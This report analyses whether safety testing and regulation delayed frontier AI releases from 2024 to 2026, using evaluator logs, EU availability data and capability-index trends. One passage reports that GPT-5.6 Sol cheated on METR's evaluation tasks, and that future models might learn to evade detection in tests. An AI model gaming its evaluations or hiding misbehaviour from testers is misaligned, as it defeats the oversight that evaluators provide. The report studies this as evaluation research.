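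Developers fix and retest safeguards last, and they can't predict how long this will take because it depends on what the testers find. They can build filters for dangerous requests early, but they must test them with the final model.

Outside evaluators can write their reports after a model's release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the group's report on Claude 3.7 to April 4, 2025. Anthropic had released the model in February. California and New York, however, require the developer's own report by the time of release.

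METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 gives an idea of how an evaluator spends a short test:

- **November 4:** OpenAI provided an early version of the model.
- **November 5:** METR sent OpenAI questions about matters such as how it had trained the model.
- **November 7:** OpenAI provided a second version, which it later said was the final one.
- **November 10:** OpenAI answered the most important questions.
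- **November 12:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- **November 14:** METR sent OpenAI a draft report.

METR published the report on November 19, and everything in it except some results on the early version dates from after the warning about the bug. METR could therefore repeat its main measurements within a week, because it already had the tests. It spent part of the rest of the two weeks waiting for OpenAI's answers and for the right version of the model.

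### Whether testing held up the releases

None of these disclosures indicates that a developer postponed a launch to give outside evaluators more time. In two cases, a developer released a model even though an evaluator hadn't been able to do the testing it wanted.

Apollo received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. It decided that developing the new experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5. UK AISI examined whether people could monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra, but couldn't complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. It also said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and included these reservations in the model's system card.

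Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have fitted outside testing into the time before launches they had already planned, rather than waiting for it, so it probably caused little or no delay. The dates of tests that evaluators did finish are less informative. METR finished testing OpenAI's o1-preview three days before its launch in September 2024, and delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's launch. In both cases, OpenAI could have been waiting for the results, or METR could have been working to a fixed date.

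Developers' own tests are more likely to cause delay, and they can affect research as well as releases. For example, OpenAI required Astra models to pass tests of whether they behaved as intended before staff could widely use them as coding agents.

### Complaints about too little time

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025, an Investing.com summary). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

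The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, so the six months seem to cover the whole testing program rather than one group's access. METR had two or three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, although other testers may have had less. Testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for about two and a half months before its launch and another six weeks after it. But the complaint about short access fits other evidence, since METR had only six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5, both before the newspaper's report.

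Test periods haven't shrunk steadily since then. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said OpenAI had given evaluators much more access than usual, which helped METR do a more meaningful evaluation (Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*). METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also credits OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions and an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning for the improvement. But UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about six working days (eight days in total) for Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 ten weeks later.

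Anthropic has partly conceded the complaint, describing the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as done at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround". OpenAI has given evaluators deeper access to some models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it let METR use a version without the usual restrictions, read the model's raw reasoning and learn about incidents inside the company. METR called the evaluation "an excellent step forward". METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for access, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions.

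### What the short tests show

When safety tests are short and don't delay a launch, the reason could be that useful testing takes little time, or that developers don't allow enough time for it. The first is plausible when a model is a small improvement on one that evaluators already know. For example, METR combined its own tests with the past trend in AI abilities and OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. Three more weeks of testing might not have changed that conclusion.

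For a model with substantially new abilities, the second explanation is more convincing. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, using tests and tools they already have. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 is an example. Evaluators with little time may also overestimate a danger because they have less chance to check a surprising result, so a longer test may benefit the developer too. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests may delay releases, and that the developer may change the model so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

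More time doesn't solve every problem, however. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Another month with the same tasks probably wouldn't have helped. METR needed long tasks that were harder to cheat on, and evaluators can build those before a model arrives.

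METR also warns that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid being caught. It believes a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Evaluators working inside the company could have that access all year without delaying any launch.

The short tests are therefore good evidence that current outside testing takes developers little time, but poor evidence that thorough testing would also take little. Extending a one-week test to the EU's 20 business days would add three weeks of testing. How much this delayed a release would depend on when the test started.

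### A worked release calendar

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and needs 30 more days for its own tests, safeguards and launch preparations, while an outside evaluator needs 21 days for testing. The table compares starting the outside test immediately with starting it only after everything else is done.

| Day | Outside test starts immediately | Outside test starts last |
|---|---|---|
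| 0 | Launch work and outside test begin | Launch work begins |
| 21 | Evaluator reports, leaving nine days for fixes | Launch work continues |
| 30 | Developer releases the model | Launch work ends and outside test begins |
| 51 | Model has been available for 21 days | Evaluator reports and developer releases the model |

Testing adds no days if the evaluator starts immediately. To do that, the evaluator must have already built its tests and agreed terms with the developer, and must be willing to test the model before the safeguards are final. If testing starts last, it adds all 21 days. This could happen if a rule required evaluators to test exactly what the public would get and the developer kept adjusting its safeguards until day 30, or if the only qualified evaluator was busy with another company's model.

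An early start doesn't guarantee a launch on day 30. If the evaluator reported a serious flaw on day 21, and fixing and retesting took 14 days, the developer would release the model on day 35, five days late but with the flaw fixed. A bug like the one in METR's test could cause a longer delay. If the developer discovered it on day 19 and the evaluator had to repeat all 21 days of work, the test would end on day 40, ten days after the planned launch. An evaluator that could repeat its main tests in a week would finish on day 26, and the launch could go ahead on time.

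A rule that required testing the final version wouldn't have to add 21 days either. The evaluator could spend 16 days testing a nearly finished version while the developer completed its launch work, and then five days checking the final one. The developer would release the model on day 35 instead of day 51, and its researchers could use the model throughout.

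## Models released late or not at all in Europe

If a rule in one place delays a model, the model should come out later there than elsewhere. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looked for such gaps by comparing the availability of 375 large language model releases in the EU and the UK with their availability in the United States. The releases were by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, from June 2018 to May 2026. About one in nine came late to the EU or never arrived, mostly because of data-protection law. The paper found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

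### What the researchers counted

A model counts as delayed if it reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, and as a non-release if it never got there. The main percentages combine the two, so a model that arrived a few days late counts as much as one that never arrived.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
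| Delay to the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The last row matters because the percentages count a minor model the same as a flagship. People in the UK never had to wait for the best model of the time, and people in the EU waited for one such model. Software developers in the EU could use that model from the first day.

Meta's high rate also raises the average. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, the other three companies' rate in the EU would be only about 6%.

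The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. They found 68 cases and tentatively classed regulation as the main cause of 56, though not necessarily the only one. In nine others, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three were in neither group, presumably because the evidence was unclear.

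The 68 cases almost certainly count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 releases is about 41 and 7% is about 26, for a total of roughly 68. A model that was late in both places would therefore count twice. Across the two markets, the 375 releases had 750 chances to be delayed, and regulation was the main cause of a delay in about 7.5% of them.

Delays became rarer over the eight years, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market. This is unlikely to be luck. At their average pace over the whole period, the four companies would have released about 20 models in five months. If each had an 11% chance of reaching the EU late, the chance that none did would be about 10%, and the companies probably released more than 20, which would make it lower. But delays tend to cluster, so a few months without one is less surprising than this calculation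 suggests.

GovAI's researchers offer two explanations for the decline: the companies have turned from research organizations into businesses, with compliance departments and good reasons to sell everywhere, and regulators have clarified how data-protection law applies to language models. The count for 2026 leaves out models that only selected organizations could use, such as Claude Mythos. The researchers suggest that US national security concerns may now restrict European access more than regulation does.

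### Meta and Europeans' public posts

The best-documented case concerns Meta's use of personal data for training. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK broadly kept after leaving the EU, requires companies to have a legal basis for using such data. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", which doesn't require people's consent, but it was unclear how far this basis covered training an AI model.

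In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its models on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. On May 22 it began sending people in Europe more than two billion notifications linking to an objection form, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* by Meta's Fratta (2024). The plan was due to take effect on June 26, according to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site. The privacy group noyb argued that the plan would breach the GDPR, and on June 14 Meta paused it.

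Meta and the regulator describe the pause differently. Fratta wrote that the regulator had asked Meta to delay the training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the regulator raised concerns and Meta then told it about the pause. Neither account mentions a formal order. Meta also announced that it couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for now, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience".

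A month later Meta also withheld a multimodal model, one that handles images, sound or video as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the company would not release its next multimodal Llama model, or later ones, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta still planned to release the model in the UK, even though the UK has a similar law. The Decoder reported that Meta also went ahead with plans to release the largest text-only Llama 3 model in the EU that July.

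The UK then resolved the training question faster than the EU. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta had resumed training on British posts by November 2024, and the UK regulator was monitoring it but not requiring it to stop. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a formal opinion. The Board issued general criteria in December. Meta revised its proposal, the Irish regulator recommended changes, and Meta planned to begin training on May 27, 2025, eleven months after the original date.

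The delay gave Europeans some extra protection. The Data Protection Commission credits the process with an easier objection form, longer notice, filters on the data and the model's output, and updated risk assessments. Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, since it had already said in June 2024 that its form was easier to use than its rivals'. But people did get much more time to object.

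This is the clearest case in which a European regulator affected training itself, and even here there is little sign of a delay in development. Meta released its next generation of models, Llama 4, in April 2025, before it began its planned training on European posts. Meta evidently didn't need that data to finish the models, though they may be weaker in European languages without it.

The same dates cast doubt on Meta's explanation that its assistant needed European training first. Meta's chatbots had reached the EU by the week of the Llama 4 release, 18 months after the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta had therefore launched the assistant without that training. Regulation had clearly stopped Meta from using the data when it wanted to, but the decision to keep the assistant out of Europe until 2025 was partly Meta's own.

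### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and a smaller model, Sonnet, on March 4, 2024. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that both were available in 159 countries through Anthropic's web app and its API, which lets developers build the models into their own software. Staff at the technology news site TNW tried the web app from Europe and were told the model wasn't accessible in their region (TNW's *Europe, meet Claude* (2024)). Anthropic opened the app to the EU on May 14, 71 days after the release.

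Europeans had to wait for the web app, but European developers could use Opus through the API as soon as Americans could, so a European company could have built it into a product in March. Anthropic had never offered the app in the EU before then, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler, so its earlier models had not been available there in that form either.

Data-protection law is the likely cause, but the evidence is indirect. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* attributes this explanation to unnamed media reports. The Decoder noted that when Anthropic launched the app in Europe, it also made its Irish subsidiary legally responsible for European users' data and changed how long it kept that data. A company would make such changes to comply with the GDPR, but this doesn't show how much of the 71 days Anthropic needed to make them. Anthropic gave no reason for the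 wait in its launch-day comments to Euronews (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches chatbot Claude in Europe*).

In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Brings Claude Chatbot to Europe* (2024), Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, said of the AI Act, "We are going to find out how they implement it." Anthropic launched Claude there before knowing how the Act would be implemented, so the Act doesn't seem to have caused the delay.

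This wait probably did not slow Anthropic's next model. European users had to pay €18 a month to use Opus in the app. A million subscribers would have brought in about €42 million over 71 days, while Anthropic had raised $7.3 billion in the previous year. The company also lost 71 days of conversations with European users, but it was still learning from users elsewhere.

Some of the 68 delays share a cause, so they are not all separate pieces of evidence. In this case, Sonnet came out on the same day through the same app, so one decision made Europeans wait 71 days for both models. Meta's dispute over training data also affected more than one product.

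### Can the stated causes be trusted?

Public sources often repeat the explanations companies choose to give for their delays. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it, and may prefer to cite "regulatory uncertainty" than admit to a shortage of servers. The law firm Taylor Wessing suggested that companies may have had strategic reasons for their European delays. Apple attributed the late arrival of its AI features to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, but the firm found the connection unclear. Apple isn't among the four companies in GovAI's dataset, but those companies have the same incentive to blame regulation.

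Companies may also hide regulatory problems. A company seeking European customers gains little from announcing that its product doesn't yet comply with European law. Some of the nine cases that GovAI attributed to other causes could therefore also have had a legal cause.

GovAI's conclusion that regulation explains most of the 68 cases would hold unless the researchers were wrong about at least 23 of the 56 they attribute to regulation. For some cases there is also evidence from regulators. Ireland's Data Protection Commission confirms that it raised concerns with Meta. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Google postponed its chatbot Bard in 2023 after the same regulator expressed concerns.

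The UK and the EU have similar data-protection laws, but the EU's rate of delay was four percentage points higher, a difference of about 15 releases. This suggests that the text of the law doesn't fully explain the delays. GovAI's researchers attribute the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower answers about how the law applies to language models. Arnal, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, reaches much the same conclusion from Meta's case. She blames the EU's complicated system of national regulators, which can interpret the same law in contradictory ways, and notes that after waiting months for the Board's opinion, the regulators still had to interpret it.

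The comparison isn't perfect, because English is also the main language in the UK. A developer whose model works well only in English can launch in the UK and the US on the same day but may want more time before launching in Poland. GovAI identified language support as one of the non-regulatory causes, so it could explain some of the four points. It doesn't explain why Meta planned to offer multimodal Llama in the UK but not in Ireland, where most people also speak English.

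### Data-protection law and the AI Act

Most of these delays stem from the GDPR, which differs from frontier safety rules because it protects personal data regardless of what a model can do with it. The main obstacle was training on personal data, and images, audio and live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text. Problems with training data can be hard to fix after training because the data has already shaped the model, whereas a developer can usually fix a missing safety report by writing it.

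However, much of the delay seems to have come from a lack of clear answers, and safety rules can be unclear too. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's voice feature in the UK in early October 2024 but didn't announce a launch across the EU until October 22, about three weeks later. The delay was reportedly due to the AI Act, and press reports pointed to its ban on inferring people's emotions. But as Taylor Wessing explains, that ban covers only workplaces and schools, so it probably didn't apply to most uses of the product.

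OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was delayed longer. It launched in late 2024 and was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), which blamed regulation in general. The UK has no AI Act, so the EU's Act can't explain the delay there.

The AI Act had little time to delay the model releases in GovAI's dataset. Its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them after the data ended. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI's researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

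Those ten months still provide some information, because several companies had signed the Code of Practice and were supposed to be following it. In the last five months, none of the four released a public model late in Europe. If preparing documents for the Commission had regularly taken longer than preparing an American launch, some models should have come out later in Europe. The companies might have been more careful, and slower, if they had faced fines.

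The data-protection delays may also become less common. In mid-2026, the European Parliament was considering part of the Digital Omnibus that would make the EU's data rules more workable for AI development, according to Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. She also warned that the EU's copyright review could make the most advanced models harder to get if regulators applied its results too rigidly.

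### Delays that affect every market

GovAI's comparison measures only how much later a model arrives in Europe than in the United States, so it leaves out delays common to both. Suppose a developer plans to launch everywhere on April 1, but EU testing takes until April 29 and the company postpones the worldwide launch until then. Everyone waits 28 days, but the release counts as on time because both markets get the model on the same day. If another rule delays the American launch by ten days and the European one by 28, the comparison shows a delay of 18 days.

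EU rules probably haven't caused long delays to launches outside Europe. Meta and Anthropic both launched in the United States first when they weren't ready to launch in Europe, and a company facing a two-month wait for Europe alone would have good reason to do the same. A delay of a few days is easier to miss, because the company might prefer to wait and launch everywhere at once rather than launch twice.

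California's law, SB 53, is a bigger problem for the comparison because it could delay the American launches against which European ones are measured. It took effect at the start of the five months in which GovAI found no European delays. If the law had made developers postpone their launches by a week in both the US and Europe, GovAI would still have found no delays. To detect a delay like that, we would have to compare the companies' releases with their own earlier schedules.

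## Release schedules before and after the rules took effect

If safety rules delayed releases or slowed development, flagship models should have come out further apart, or improved more slowly, once the rules applied. There is little sign of either after the EU's duties began in August 2025 or after California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Gaps between releases lengthened after June 2026, when the US government began reviewing models before release, but capability scores have risen faster since then. This crude comparison could detect a delay of two or three months, but probably not a delay of two or three weeks.

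### Flagship releases since 2024

The table covers each company's leading general-purpose models. It leaves out cheaper models, updates that kept the same name, and the "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models. Most of the dates up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 1, 2025 | GPT-4o (May 13, 2024), o1-preview (Sept. 12), o1 (Dec. 17), GPT-4.5 (Feb. 27, 2025), o3 (Apr. 16) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar. 4, 2024), 3.5 Sonnet (June 20), 3.7 Sonnet (Feb. 24, 2025), Opus 4 (May 22) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 14, 2024), 2.0 Pro (Feb. 5, 2025), 2.5 Pro (Mar. 31) |
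| August 2 to December 31, 2025 (EU duties) | GPT-5 (Aug. 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov. 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec. 11) | Opus 4.1 (Aug. 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sept. 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov. 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov. 18) |
| January 1 to June 9, 2026 (SB 53 added) | GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb. 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar. 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr. 23) | Opus 4.6 (Feb. 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr. 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (June 9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb. 19) |
| After June 9, 2026 (US review added) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sept. 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | Fable 5.1 (by Sept. 3), Fable 5.2 (Nov. 9) | Gemini 4 models (fall) |

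Fable 5 counts as predating the US review because Anthropic released it a few days before the government intervened. The release date for Fable 5.2 comes from Voss's *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (2026).

The next table gives the average number of days between consecutive flagship releases. Each gap counts toward the period in which it ended.

| | Before August 2, 2025 | August to December 2025 | January to June 9, 2026 | After June 9, 2026 |
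|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85 | 80 | 44 | About 68 |
| Anthropic | 148 | 62 | 49 | 77 |
| Google | 161 | 232 | 93 | At least 175 |

Google's row is the least reliable because each of its middle two figures comes from a single gap between releases. Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025 without renaming it, and measuring from the June update would reduce the 232 days to 166. The long wait for Gemini 4 began in February 2026, well before the US review. During that wait, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from its cheaper line that scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the company's best model still improved.

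If a rule adds the same wait before every launch, it lengthens only the gap between releases that includes the rule's start date, so an average over many gaps can hide the delay. For SB 53, that gap was 56 days at OpenAI, 73 at Anthropic and 93 at Google. The gaps at OpenAI and Google were shorter than their average gaps over the previous five months. Anthropic's was 11 days longer than its average, which could be due to new paperwork, the holidays or chance.

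The gap between the last release before the EU's duties began and the first one after was 113 days at OpenAI, four weeks longer than its earlier average, and 75 days at Anthropic, about half its earlier average. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both came out within a week after the duties began. Enforcement for models already on the market would not start until 2027, so a company worried about the duties would have had good reason to launch a week earlier if it could.

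The evidence of delay is stronger for the summer of 2026. OpenAI took 77 days to follow GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, longer than any of its previous four gaps. Anthropic took between 65 and 86 days to follow Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. The range reflects that Fable 5.1 isn't on Epoch AI's list of models, which runs to August 13, but was available when the newsletter Latent Space compared it with GPT-6 Astra at Astra's launch. That summer included both government holds and voluntary pauses by the companies, and the release dates alone don't show how much delay each caused.

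Rivals also affect each other's schedules. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), Gemini 3 prompted a flurry of announcements, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 followed within about three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic then released their first flagship models under SB 53 on the same day, February 5. A company may hurry or delay a model to match a competitor's launch, independently of any legal requirement.

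The gaps between releases vary a lot even when the rules don't change. OpenAI's 12 gaps between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 28 to 122 days, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 31 days. OpenAI's average gap rose by about 24 days after June 2026, but a difference of less than about 50 days between two averages of three gaps each could easily be chance.

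### What the capability index measures

Release dates don't show whether a model is a minor update or a major advance. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by estimating how capable each model is. According to Epoch AI, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks and gives more credit for doing well on hard ones.

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D, and assumed that

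score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score near zero and much stronger ones near 100%, so each benchmark is informative only for models with capability near its difficulty. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their tests.

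Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Progress across the starting dates

The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by six points a year. At 14 points a year, the score rises by about 0.3 points in a week, 1.1 in the 20 business days that the EU's code recommends for testing, 1.2 in 30 days, and 1.6 in six weeks.

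The line was at least as steep after the rules took effect as before. If the rules had slowed development, it should have become less steep. The table uses the record-setting models closest to the starting dates, including Pro versions, with scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| From | To | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 12, 2024) | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 13.4 points in 329 days | 14.8 |
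| GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 11, 2025) | 5.1 points in 126 days | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 11, 2025) | Fable 5 (June 9, 2026) | 7.4 points in 180 days | 15.0 |

The rates agree this closely partly by luck. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2, and a two-point change in its score in either direction would move the middle rate to about 9 or 20. Still, the three periods together show no sign of a slowdown.

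Progress in public models stalled briefly in the summer of 2026. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5 between June 9 and August 13, while the trend implied a gain of about 2.5 points. The companies then caught up with the trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, and the trend for Astra's release date was 165.3.

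The latest models are further ahead of the trend. Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to the November 11 edition of Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The trend for its release date was about 168, so it was six points, or five months, ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top, as Hong notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Some of the six points may come from changes in the index, because by November Epoch AI had raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169. Subtracting the same three points from Fable 5.2's score would still leave it more than two months ahead.

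### The distance between competitors

A delay of a few weeks matters more when rivals are close behind. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and o1 later led for a little over three months. Every other model has led for less time than o1. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, which compiles data from release trackers, reports that the average time between record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later. By July 2026 it had risen to 28 days.

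GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equaled about 52 days of progress. A 30-day hold on Astra would have used up more than half of that lead and kept Anthropic in first place for another month. That would have embarrassed OpenAI, though it is less clear how many customers it would have lost. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164, so a company buying a model to write code might not have been waiting for Astra.

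Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. On the trend line, eight points would take almost seven months; the difference may be because records move in jumps.

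The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to optimize more aggressively for benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't optimize for.

If the lag is three months, a 30-day release delay cuts closed models' lead in public use by a third. It cuts their lead in research by less, because developers keep using the models internally.

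### Other changes at the same time

All three companies came under the rules at the same time, so none of them shows what would have happened without regulation. Chinese developers are the nearest thing to a control group. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model with about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of California's threshold and just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the rules had slowed the American companies, developers like DeepSeek should have caught up. Instead, their average lag grew from three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate to four months in 2026. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because Chinese developers also face US limits on chip exports, and because developers that learn from the leaders' models may slow down when the leaders do.

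AI's growing role in AI research could also hide a delay caused by the rules. Latent Space reports that Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had been hoping for. Suppose AI tools make research 20% faster while the rules make it 15% slower. Progress would then run at 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 times its old rate, and the index would rise by 14.3 points a year instead of 14. That change would be too small to notice, even though the index would have risen by 16.8 points without the rules.

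Companies also did some of the required work before the rules applied, which may have delayed releases in the "before" period and made the change look smaller.

The index also might not change much if rules slowed progress on tasks that are harder to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures after reasoning models arrived. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The essay *General capability* suggests that the 2024 acceleration may be partly an artifact of how benchmarks measure models.

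### How large an effect would show

These data can show a very large change, such as the 90% acceleration in the index that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, but the delays in dispute are much smaller. For a record-setting model released on November 12, 2026, Epoch AI's trend predicted a score of 168.0, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. A single model would therefore have to score about 3.5 points below the trend, or be released about three months late, to look unusual.

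Several models together can reveal a smaller delay than one model can. The 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 were typically about 1.2 points above or below the trend, which is a month of progress. Only four of them came out after SB 53 took effect, and those four averaged 0.4 points above the trend. A rough calculation from the models' scatter around the trend suggests that a permanent delay starting in January 2026 would have to reach about 2.3 points, or two months, before we could confidently distinguish it from chance.

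Revisions to the index can also be as large as the delays being measured. Fable 5 scored 161.0 in an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, and 162.5 in the September version, slightly above it. That 1.5-point increase equals about 39 days of progress, which is longer than the EU's recommended testing period.

A slower rate of progress would take longer to detect than a one-time delay. If every leading developer slowed to 86% of its old rate, as in the earlier example of a 30-day wait that blocks the next model, the index would rise by 12 points a year instead of 14. After six months, the best public model would score one point lower than it otherwise would, which is within the normal scatter. The shortfall would take about 14 months to reach 2.3 points, and SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months.

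## The US government's holds on models in summer 2026

The gaps between releases vary too much to reveal a delay of two or three weeks. But in June 2026 the US government held back models from two companies, and the dates are public, so we can measure those delays directly. On June 12 it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to postpone the public release of GPT-5.6. These events are the closest thing to an experiment on government holds, although they involved only two companies, and voluntary pauses that summer also affected their schedules.

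### The executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days. The section of the order that covers this framework explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

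The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not when it plans to release it to the public. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. A developer that held a finished model for the full 30 days and then, like OpenAI, gave only partners access for 13 days would release it to the public after 43 days.

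An earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump rejected that draft after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the final version doesn't settle what happens if the 30 days pass and the agencies haven't finished testing, or disagree with the developer about a fix. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of angering the government. The agencies could realistically fail to finish in time, because one of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff.

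### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defense program, could use it.

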